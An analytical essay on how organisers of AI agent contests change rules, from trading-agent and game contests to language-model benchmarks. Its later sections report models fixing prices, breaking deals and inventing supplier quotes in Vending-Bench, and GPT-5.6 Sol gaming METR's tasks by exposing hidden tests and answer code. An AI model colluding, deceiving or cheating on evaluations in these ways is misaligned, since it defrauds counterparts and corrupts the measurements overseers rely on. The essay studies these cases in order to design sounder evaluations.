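The contest's organizers and entrants regarded the rush as a design flaw. According to Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, the rush distracted entrants from problems such as scheduling the factory, bidding for customers and managing stock. It also made luck more important, because suppliers handled the day's requests in random order.

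For 2004, the organisers revised the suppliers' pricing, divided the customers into market segments and added a storage charge. Agents still ordered heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold for the remaining rounds. Even then, in games without blocking, agents ordered 14 per cent more on day 0 than in 2003.

A simple two-player game shows how a charge can fail like this. Each player either buys parts early or waits. If both wait, each earns 6. If one buys early and the other waits, the early buyer earns 9 and the other earns 1. If both buy early, each earns 3. The organiser then charges early buyers an amount c:

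| Charge | Against a rival that waits: wait / buy early | Against a rival that buys early: wait / buy early | Equilibrium | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 9 | 1 / 3 | Both buy early | 3 |
| 1 | 6 / 8 | 1 / 2 | Both buy early | 2 |
| 2.5 | 6 / 6.5 | 1 / 0.5 | Each buys early half the time | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6 / 5 | 1 / −1 | Both wait | 6 |

With a charge of 1, buying early is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Both players still buy early and each earns 1 less, so the organiser has only made the game worse.

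When the charge c is between 2 and 3, each player does better by doing the opposite of its rival. One can settle on buying early and the other on waiting, or each can buy early with probability 3 − c, which is one half when the charge is 2.5. When the charge is above 3, waiting is always better, so nobody pays the charge.

An organiser who raised the charge in small steps would see no improvement until it passed 2, and might give up too soon. The organiser of a real contest doesn't have a table of payoffs like this, so they can't tell in advance whether a higher charge will eventually work.

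### Estimating the effect of a rule by simulation

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. When the game is too complicated to analyse on paper, researchers can estimate the payoffs by simulation. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman applied this approach to the supply-chain contest in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2006).

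The researcher first lists the strategies that agents might use and the rule settings to compare. For each setting, the researcher simulates games with different combinations of strategies and records the average payoffs. The researcher then uses these payoffs to estimate which combinations are equilibria, and so how agents are likely to behave. The organiser can then choose the setting whose equilibrium comes closest to the behaviour the contest is meant to encourage. If a setting has several equilibria, a cautious organiser judges it by the worst one.

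The two-player game above has only three different combinations (both wait, both buy early, or one does each), but the supply-chain contest has far more. Kiekintveld and his co-authors used copies of Deep Maize that differed only in the size of their day-0 order, which ranged from 0 to 1.5 times the agent's tournament order in steps of 0.3. Six agents choosing among these six sizes can form 462 different combinations, or 2,310 across the five storage charges the researchers tested first.

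A game took about an hour, so they could not simulate all of these combinations thoroughly. They started with ten random combinations for each charge, then concentrated on the most promising ones, checking whether any agent would gain by switching. Over six months they ran 2,670 games and covered about a tenth of the combinations. They counted a combination as reasonably stable if no tested switch would gain an agent more than $2.5 million. This is a loose standard, given that the winner of the 2004 final made an average profit of $10.28 million.

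Higher storage charges did reduce early ordering, but not by enough. Kiekintveld and colleagues added up the six agents' order multipliers. A total of 3 committed about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. At an annual storage charge of 100 per cent, the average in the 2004 tournament, their estimates of the total ranged from about 3 to 4.5. The real agents ordered somewhat more, but ordering a lot on day 0 was clearly rational.

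The researchers then looked for a charge that would bring the total below 2, though even 2 was higher than they wanted. Extending the trend in a straight line gave 320 per cent. But when they simulated that charge, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, hardly lower than at 200 per cent, and the agents almost always lost money. Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that no reasonable setting was likely to work.

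One probable reason is that agents paid for the stock they held, not for the orders they placed. An agent could order on day 0 and have the parts delivered in stages throughout the game, as Deep Maize did, securing its supplies early while paying for little storage. A higher storage charge would encourage it to spread out its deliveries, but not necessarily to order later.

### What the simulations left out

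The analysis covered only how much to order on day 0, and none of the simulated agents could block the others. Yet blocking helped decide the 2004 final. The new pricing had made Deep Maize's original version of blocking too expensive, but FreeAgent, the winner, blocked orders for all components except processors. Processors make up about half the cost of a PC's parts, and FreeAgent bought its own on day 0, like almost every other agent.

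Three rivals had a backup plan and placed large orders the next day, and two of them finished second and third. Deep Maize had no backup plan and ended its games with an average of more than 12,000 unsold processors, mostly because it lacked the parts to go with them. FreeAgent's tactic meant that it paid at least 24 per cent more than any rival for the other components, but it partly made up for this by selling its PCs at good prices.

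Simulation is therefore better at ruling out a change than at approving one. If early ordering is profitable even among a few simple strategies, the change has probably failed. If it isn't, an entrant may still find a strategy that nobody simulated. Organisers can reduce this risk by including a few deliberately hostile strategies, such as one that makes huge requests and cancels them.

Researchers have also used the method to choose a setting rather than reject one. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes a study based on another contest in the same series, in which agents competed in online advertising. For each version of the auction rules, the researchers worked out how the best agents from the tournament would play, then compared the advertising seller's revenue. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) reports that they analysed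 14 versions of the game and identified the one with the highest revenue.

Testing every setting is slow, so Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Empirical Mechanism Design*, use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the next setting to test. If they can, the organisers should also retrain learned controllers under each setting. A controller trained under the old rules keeps using the strategy it learned, so running it unchanged shows how much worse it would do under the new rules, but not what its maker would train next.

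### Changing the suppliers instead

After the second contest, Collins led a deeper redesign that took effect in 2005. Suppliers now hold back about half of their future capacity for later orders, so agents can't buy up everything on day 0. Suppliers also track how many of their offers each agent accepts. An agent that turns down too many pays higher prices and has more trouble getting parts, which discourages blocking.

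The organisers also changed the balance of supply and demand. Under the earlier rules, a fairly simple agent could do well just by keeping its factory busy. In the redesigned game, customers don't normally buy everything that six such agents can produce. Some entrants still tried this approach in the early rounds of 2005, and destructive price wars were common until those agents were eliminated.

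Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) write in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that day-0 ordering appears to have become far less important. Collins and colleagues go further and say that entrants can no longer manipulate the game in ways that subvert its purpose. Collins's group was judging its own redesign, but Jordan and his co-authors came from the Michigan team, which had exploited the old rules. Agents can still mislead one another because they see only the highest and lowest prices for each PC model. An agent can make an isolated sale at a very low price to convince its rivals that the market has fallen.

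The 2005 changes probably worked better because they dealt with the reasons for ordering early. The storage charge only penalised holding stock, a possible consequence of ordering early that agents could largely avoid by scheduling their deliveries.

### Good play or an exploit?

A strategy can dominate a contest simply because it is good. The A* search that won the 2009 Mario contest was a legitimate way to play, but once a controller could clear every level, the levels no longer separated the best entries. The organisers therefore kept search legal and built harder levels for 2010.

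Togelius and colleagues had noticed that no controller could handle dead ends, where the level splits into several paths and a player can't tell in advance which ones lead to the goal. A controller that picks the wrong path has to go back and try another. A* would eventually find the way in theory, but it has too many possibilities to consider. If backing out takes two seconds, or 50 actions, even two sensible choices for each action give about 10¹⁵ sequences. Many of them lead to nearly the same position, but a simple search still runs out of time.

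As the organisers expected, controllers that relied purely on search did worse in 2010, and none of the nine entries cleared every level. The winner, REALM, from the University of Southern Maine, used evolved rules to choose what to do next and A* to work out how to do it. The harder levels thus encouraged a new kind of design without excluding A*, the old winner's method. The organisers also opened a separate learning track, in which a controller could play the same level 10,000 times before its scored attempt. It drew only four entries in 2010, and a version of REALM won that too.

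The organisers of the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, wanted to compare ways of programming groups of cooperating agents, and did not want a clever shortcut to decide the result. *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues, 2020) describes one task in which teams had to herd cows into a corral. The cows ran away from the agents, so the organisers expected that several agents would have to work together to move a herd. One team instead had each agent work alone, pushing a single cow, and it beat every other team, although it was not officially competing.

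Pushing one cow at a time was closer to an exploit than to good play, because it let agents catch cows without cooperating. The organisers responded by making the cows stay in groups and avoid agents more strongly, so that a lone agent could achieve nothing. They also added fences with gates that stayed open only while an agent stood on a switch. They concluded that the features they wanted to see "need to be enforced rather than rewarded". The same problem arose in 2016, when agents could earn money by assembling products together but too few teams did so. The organisers made joint assembly mandatory the following year.

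If the organisers make cooperation necessary, however, a win shows only which team cooperated best, not whether cooperation is the best way to do the task. This suited the Clausthal organisers, who wanted to compare programming methods.

### A fix that the winner also solved

An older case shows the risk of changing rules to stop one design. In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. He designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program he had written to search for promising designs and for better ways of searching. The fleet had a great many ships, most of them small and slow.

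The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and fleets now needed to be agile, but Lenat won again. He said Eurisko had found that a fleet could destroy its own damaged ships so they did not slow down the rest. He also said that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

Most of what people know about Eurisko's part in this comes from Lenat himself. In a 1983 article about the program, he said he had regularly reviewed its results and steered it in useful directions, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. The victories are therefore weak evidence of what Eurisko could do alone. However the credit is divided, an entrant with an automatic search can run it again under the new rules, so organisers should run such a search themselves before publishing the rules.

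### Small changes or a new game

Small rule changes let entrants keep most of their work and let researchers compare results from one edition to the next. If the organisers change one thing at a time, they can see the effect of each change. In the 2004 supply-chain contest, they changed the pricing, the customers and the storage charge together, so they could not tell from the tournament alone which changes had helped.

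The organisers of CASC, the theorem-proving contest mentioned in the first section, favour gradual change for another reason. TPTP advises organisers to influence research carefully and gently, and to base the design on science rather than intuition. A sudden change can push all the entrants in a direction the organisers chose by intuition.

But small changes also favour entrants who have been tuning their programs to the same game for years. This is a bigger problem in a game with a fixed map than in theorem proving, where the organisers can draw new problems from a large collection. Patches can also accumulate without solving the underlying problem, as with RoboCup's passing mode, which the league introduced, revised and then dropped. Some changes also have larger effects than they seem to. When the MineRL organisers disguised Minecraft's actions, they kept the same game but made much of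 the entrants' knowledge useless.

A new game every year removes these advantages, and an old exploit rarely carries over. But it replaces tested rules with untested ones, and the organisers may spend each edition discovering faults they never get to fix. Entrants also have to start again. Ahlbrecht and his co-authors write that one of their scenarios, set in a city with real street maps, required a lot of work from teams before they saw any results. The organisers also had to test extensively to find settings that produced good games.

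Their own contest took a middle course, keeping most scenarios for three or four years with small changes before replacing them. The cow-herding game ran from 2008 to 2010, a game about exploring Mars from 2011 to 2014, and the city game from 2016 to 2018. Ahlbrecht and colleagues report that nobody found a simple strategy that beat every opponent in the Mars game, so there was less need to intervene.

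As a default, it seems sensible for organisers to repair a game as long as they can still use its results to answer their original question, and to replace it when the leading entries differ mainly in how well their makers know that particular game. They can develop the replacement while the old contest is still running and let a few teams try it first.

### How to make the change

Organisers can often spot a dominant strategy in the entries' behaviour before it shows in the rankings. In the supply-chain contest, the game logs recorded TacTex's large orders in the first qualifying round, long before most other entries had copied them. Organisers should decide in advance what to monitor, such as how much agents buy on the first day or how often a car stops before the end of its route, and check after each round whether the leading entries are becoming more alike.

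Organisers can test whether a strategy has really taken over. Jordan and colleagues simulated different combinations of six agents from the 2005 contest and found the most profitable single switch of agent for each combination. To save time, they assigned agents in pairs, which cut the number of combinations from 462 to 56. An agent would have dominated the game if every series of switches had ended with that agent in all the places. Instead, the switches led into a loop of three combinations, so no agent was the best choice in every situation.

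To judge whether a dominant strategy is an exploit, the organisers can add it to a simple baseline program and enter that program in a trial contest. If the baseline beats entries that are much better at the intended task, the strategy is probably replacing the skill the contest is supposed to measure. If the baseline still does badly, the strategy may help only entrants who are already good, and the organisers can allow it or make the task harder.

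When the organisers simulate possible fixes, they should avoid settings that only just work. In the two-player game, if the charge is 3.1 and the rival waits, waiting earns 0.1 more than buying early. If earnings vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 5, the organisers would need about 40,000 games with each choice for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a charge of 4, the difference is 1 and about 400 games with each choice are enough. A wider margin also gives entrants a clearer reason to change. Organisers can reduce the number of games further by correcting for luck. Estelle and his co-authors did this by estimating how customer demand affected profits and adjusting their results for it.

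The announcement should give the exact rule, the reason for it and the date it takes effect, and come with updated software. Entrants with learned controllers need time to retrain them, which can take weeks. Organisers who reserve the right to act during a contest can also say in advance what they will do. For example, the supply-chain organisers could have announced at the start that they would raise the storage charge to a stated level if day-0 orders exceeded a certain amount in the qualifying round. Entrants could then have prepared for both cases.

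Finally, organisers should give each set of rules a version number and publish it with every score, as CARLA's did when they replaced their penalty formula. They should also keep the old software available and rerun a few earlier entries under the new rules. Suppose last year's winner scored 80 under the old rules and this year's scored 70 under the new ones. If last year's winner scores only 60 when rerun under the new rules, this year's winner is 10 points better on the same test.

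Part of that gap may come only from this year's entrants having prepared for the new rules when last year's winner had not. To check, the organisers can also run the new winner under the old rules, preferably after its makers have had time to adapt it. If it wins under both sets of rules, the improvement is unlikely to come from the rule change alone.

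## Running contests for language-model agents

A language model is a program trained to predict and produce text, and it can take part in a contest in two ways. It can play the game directly, reading a description of each situation and replying with an action. Or it can write a program that plays, as a human entrant would, and revise that program after studying its matches. Either way, it needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and an interface to the game.

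Whether a model plays directly or writes a program that plays limits which games a contest can use. The Game Arena platform, described below, allows a model up to 60 minutes per action in poker, whereas the TORCS car races allowed 10 milliseconds. A language model would be far too slow to drive in those races, but it could write a controller for them. Organisers can also keep a submitted program and rerun it cheaply years later, whereas a model on a company's servers is available only until the company retires it.

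### Old contests with new entrants

Tsinghua University in Beijing holds a programming contest with a new game each year. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 12 of the old games into a test called AAArena. They collected 1,920 programs that people had written for the original contests, gave each a fixed rating, and had language models write programs to compete against them.

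For each game, the model receives the rules, the rankings, a software kit, a guide to the replays and the source code of one program, which had ranked 40th. It can test its own program in up to 128 small matches against opponents of its choice, each with a detailed replay. It can also run up to 16 full evaluations against the whole pool, which return an Elo rating, a rank and the result against every opponent. The model decides when to use them. Its final score is the best rating from any full evaluation, which slightly overstates the program's strength, as the next section explains. A run ends early if the program reaches first place.

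Yang, Liu and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness, ran each three times per game and reported the median. In the table, the size of the rules is the number of elements needed to write them in a formal language, which is 1,551 for chess.

| Game | Programs in the pool | Size of the rules | Best rank | Combinations that came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1,127 | 1 | 4 |
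| SnakeGo | 141 | 1,538 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1,539 | 1 | 7 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1,823 | 1 | 3 |
| AntWar | 114 | 2,160 | 5 | 0 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 2,297 | 1 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 2,531 | 1 | 6 |
| Generals | 197 | 2,683 | 10 | 0 |
| Dorado | 323 | 4,241 | 2 | 0 |
| Miracle | 253 | 4,391 | 6 | 0 |
| LOTA | 200 | 4,513 | 15 | 0 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 6,368 | 5 | 0 |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came first in six of the twelve games, meaning that its program was rated higher than every archived program. No new program did so in the other six. A program could come first without beating the old leader head-to-head. The model also studied the same opponents that determined its score, so the results don't show how it would do against unfamiliar ones.

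Yang, Liu and colleagues observe that models did worse in games with longer rules. Models came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules and in one of the six with the longest. But pool size predicts the results equally well, since models came first in five of the six games with the smallest pools and in one of the six with the largest. Coming first is harder among 323 programs than among 44, so the table can't show whether longer rules or more rivals made the models do worse.

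It is also unclear how much of Opus 5.5's lead came from the model, because Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, while the other six models ran in OpenAI's Codex. Running Opus 5.5 in Codex as well would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

The budget gave every model the same number of matches but didn't limit how much the models read and wrote between matches. OpenAI's GPT6-sol used 260 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) over the 12 games and came first in four, while Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million and came first in three.

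The models mostly wrote simple programs that a careful person might write in an afternoon. In the 84 best programs, fixed rules and hand-weighted scores made up an average of 79 per cent of the decision-making code. Only seven programs used more than a tenth of that code to look ahead through possible moves, the method that won the early Mario and card-game contests.

### From 41st to second in Dorado

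In Dorado, each of two players defends a base and recruits heroes, who mine gold to pay for upgrades and more heroes. A player wins by destroying the other's base. If both bases survive to the turn limit, the player with the greater total of gold and hero value wins. GLM-5.3 took its program from 41st place to second out of more than 300. The model comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, which sponsored the study.

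GLM-5.3 made little progress at first. Its early revisions concerned when to attack and how many heroes to use in defence, and after six full evaluations the program was 35th. GLM-5.3 then turned to the mining rules. A mine pays at the rate of its best single miner, so a second hero at the same mine adds nothing. GLM-5.3 revised the program to stop counting dead heroes as miners and increased the penalty for sending two heroes to one mine, which brought the program to 29th. It increased the penalty again, and the program reached 18th. Most mines also open only for limited periods, and once the program kept track of these it rose to 14th.

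The program made its biggest single gain next, jumping from 14th to third after it concentrated its upgrades on two heroes instead of spreading them, while protecting its income from mining. GLM-5.3 then allowed one hero to counterattack, but only when the enemy had been aggressive for some time, and the program reached second place in the last full evaluation.

A team of four heroes dropped GLM-5.3's program to 46th, and unrestricted use of an ability called Sacrifice dropped it to 43rd. GLM-5.3 went back to its best version each time, so each failure used up only one evaluation. Scoring entrants on their best version therefore encourages bold experiments. If the last submission had counted instead, a cautious entrant would have stopped after reaching third place.

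### How much the feedback helped

Yang, Liu and colleagues used GLM-5.3 in Pacman, AntWar and Miracle to test which kinds of feedback matter. In one test, they told the model only whether the program had won, instead of giving it detailed replays. They conclude that the replays improved performance in all three games.

Readers can use the paper's other results to check this against the normal variation between runs. GLM-5.3 appears four times in the paper with detailed replays and opponents it chose itself. The only stated difference in set-up is that it had to test four opponents at a time in two cases and could choose how many to test in the other two.

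| Game | Ratings with detailed replays | Rating with results only |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2,097, 2,236, 2,282, 2,704 | 1,710 |
| AntWar | 1,119, 1,181, 1,209, 1,464 | 881 |
| Miracle | 1,437, 1,482, 1,519, 1,528 | 1,461 |

On Pacman and AntWar, the program written without replays did worse than the other four, so the replays very probably helped. On Miracle, its result fell within the normal range.

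The findings on the choice of opponents are weaker. GLM-5.3 either chose its own opponents, worked its way up the ranking from 30th place, drew opponents at random, or played only the top four. Working up the ranking gave ratings of 2,128, 1,312 and 1,449 in the three games, all within the range GLM-5.3 achieved when it chose its own opponents. Playing only the top four gave the worst result in all three games. If the method made no difference, one of the four would still finish last in every game about one time in 16, so this result is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because heavy losses to every opponent give little information about which changes to a program help.

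GLM-5.3 could also learn from matches between other people's programs. It reached 15th place on Miracle this way, compared with 26th in the main experiment. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that other players' matches can help a model improve after its progress stalls. However, one of the four runs in the table above also reached 15th using only its own matches.

More testing helped little in the hardest games. Yang, Liu and colleagues extended four of GLM-5.3's runs to three times the original budget. The model stayed 17th in Generals and 22nd in LOTA, but rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from ninth to sixth in AntWar2.

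### CodeClash and the human programs

An earlier contest of the same type, *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), had eight models write programs to compete against one another in six games, including poker, Halite and Core War (where programs fight inside a simulated computer's memory). Each tournament matched two models over 15 rounds. In each round, both models had up to 30 turns to edit their programs, which then played each other. The models received the match logs but couldn't see the opponent's code, and their only memory of earlier rounds was what they had written in their own files.

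All eight used the same simple harness, which let them run terminal commands and did little else. The ranking is therefore easier to interpret than AAArena's, though a simple harness may suit some models better than others. After 1,680 tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an Elo rating of 1,389, followed by GPT-5 with 1,360 and o3 with 1,343. Sonnet 4.5 came only fourth in poker.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that models adapt badly after a setback. Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Part of this drop would occur even if models adapted well, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent in the next round. Suppose a model wins 95 per cent of its rounds against half of its opponents and 47 per cent against the other half. It would win 71 per cent overall but only 51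 per cent after a loss, even if losing had no effect on how well it played. The measured drop is larger, so the conclusion may still be right.

In another experiment, models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99 per cent of rounds and won slightly fewer than before. GPT-5 read the code in 13 per cent of rounds and won 75 per cent, about eight points more than before. Publishing the entries' code, as some organisers do, may therefore not help these entrants much.

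The models did poorly against human-written programs, and the best of them did not win a single round against an expert's. Yang, Lieret and colleagues then built two ladders of human programs, 58 for a game called RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and no model reached the top of either. How far the models got is less clear. If first place is the top of the ladder, the best results were Sonnet 4.5's win over the 43rd program in RobotRumble and GPT-5's win over the 201st in Core War. But the paper calls GPT-5 mini's results of 57 and 260 the best, which would put it almost at the top of both ladders. The first reading fits better with the other results and with the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap remains.

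The ladder's rules also made it hard to climb. To advance, a model had to win most of seven rounds, including the last, and most runs ended because the model lost the last round. A program with a 70 per cent chance of winning each round has an 87 per cent chance of winning most of the seven, but only a 65 per cent chance of doing so and also winning the last. The last-round requirement therefore cuts its chance of getting past ten such opponents in a row from 26 per cent to about 1 per cent.

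AAArena's six first places suggest that models have improved since 2025, but the two tests differ in too many ways to say by how much. AAArena uses other games and other people's programs, and it doesn't limit editing to 30 turns.

### A market where breaking a deal pays

When a language model plays the game itself, its instructions become part of the rules. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers by email. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score is an average over five runs. Each run is scored only on the final bank balance, and the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise it.

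In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026), summarising a report by TechCrunch, writes that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

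The scoring made it attractive to agree on a price and then undercut it. If every customer buys from the cheapest machine and all three charge $2.15, each makes 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. A machine that charges $2.14 makes 64 cents on every bottle, nearly three times as much, until the others respond. Defecting therefore pays best in the short run, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the scoring deducted no points for price-fixing or broken promises.

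Similar behaviour had appeared before. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in Arena, and Inc. described how it invented lower quotes from other distributors to get a discount from a supplier. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, two versions later, still joined cartels, but less often, and made less money. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then described a return to deceptive negotiation. Fable 5 was the only one of three models in Arena to start price-fixing, and it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

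The evidence that several models sometimes fix prices and mislead suppliers in these simulations is therefore fairly strong, although almost all of it comes from one company. How often they do so is much less certain, because the competing models changed from round to round and a model can fix prices only if others agree to. It is also unclear whether deception helps. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relayed a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company's GPT-5.5 beat a less honest Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, but Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison.

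Reports disagree about who won in July. TechFeed, a Japanese site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed lists that figure as Opus 5's average when running a machine without competitors. Organisers who give solo and competitive tests similar names should expect people to confuse them.

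The behaviour is also weaker evidence of how a model would act in a real business than the headlines suggest. Telling a model to do whatever it takes comes close to permitting deception. Andon Labs could measure that instruction's effect by rerunning the same models against the same rivals with one added sentence banning price-fixing and false statements. If the cartels disappeared, the original instruction would account for much of the behaviour. If they continued, the finding would be more serious, because the models would be breaking an explicit rule.

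### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the contest platform Kaggle, began with a chess exhibition in August 2025. Eight models played a knockout, and the first to 2.5 points won each match, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. A match of at most four games is a poor test of which model is better. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that Game Arena was adding poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles.

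*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger round-robins between models that were leading in February 2026. None of the models could use tools such as a chess engine.

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. The harness gave a model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. It flagged illegal moves without explaining why they were illegal, and after four failed attempts the model lost. The contest therefore tested whether a model could keep track of the board as well as plan. Weaker models made more illegal moves as the games went on. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1,325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1,297 and o3 with 1,009.

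In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands, half of them replays with the seats swapped. Traditional computer poker contests treated each hand separately, but these models played in blocks of 100 hands with a full record of the block so far, and the harness revealed both players' cards after every hand. This helps a model learn its opponent's habits, but it also exposes every bluff. The instructions told models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model without that goal might reasonably play to protect its money.

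GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets) and had a winning record against all nine opponents. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three, but came third with 27.1 because it won heavily against weak opponents, as Tartanian2 had in the 2008 poker contest. Grok 4's heavy wins came mainly against GPT-5 mini, which accounted for just over two thirds of all the losses in the field.

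Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill a villager each night, and by day all players debate and vote on whom to eliminate. Some roles are easier to win with, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated each model's contribution in each role from about 31,500 games. The two Gemini models again ranked highest. In poker, however, Gemini 3 Pro was eighth out of ten and lost money, so a model's result in one game was a poor predictor of its result in another.

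### One model, two scores

The harness can matter more than any difference between models. The clearest case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and gives the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

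| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the provider adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. Astra reasons privately before each action. With the standard harness, it can keep only the notes it writes down, whereas the provider adapter preserves its reasoning and condenses a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on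 the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings it uses in its own products. It has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it ran Astra itself. The standard harness is still useful because it gives every company's model the same interface, but a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

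People sometimes omit the harness label when they repeat a score. Many compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's result came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

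### Three ways to count cheating

The organisers' treatment of cheating can change a score even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
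|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

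An invented example shows how each rule for scoring cheating can mislead. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and about 71 per cent (50 out of 70) if the organisers discard the 30 tasks it cheated on.

Counting the cheats as successes gives credit for skills the test was not meant to measure. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding them assumes that the 30 tasks were about as hard as the rest. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are easier and the score is too high. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

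For most contests, METR's usual rule is the best of the three for the official ranking because it never rewards detected cheating. It does reward cheating that the organisers miss, so they should publish how they looked for cheating and how often they found it. They can also fix the fault and rerun the affected tasks, which is the only way to find out whether the model could have solved them without cheating.

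### What organisers have to state

These cases show that a model's name and its score are not enough for readers to interpret a result. Organisers need to fix five further things before the first match and publish them with the ranking. The table gives possible wording for a contest in which models write programs:

| Subject | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Harness | All models use version 2 of our harness. It keeps their private reasoning and condenses the history after 200,000 tokens. |
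| Budget | Each run has 100 small matches, 10 full evaluations and 50 million tokens. |
| Instructions | We publish the full text. It tells the model to maximise its rank and forbids it to interfere with the scoring software. |
| Network access | Models can reach the match server and nothing else. We log every attempt to connect elsewhere. |
| Cheating | A program that reads hidden files or alters results scores zero for that evaluation. We publish every case. |

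If companies want to use their own harnesses, the organisers can open a second track for them but should also run at least the top two models in the common harness. If their order stays the same, the harness is unlikely to explain it. A token limit does not make costs equal, because companies charge different prices, so organisers should also report the money spent.

Organisers should word the instructions with particular care when the score alone would reward something they don't want. Telling a model to "win at any cost" tests something different from telling it to "win within these rules". METR believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so organisers should try two or three versions before the contest and look at behaviour as well as scores.

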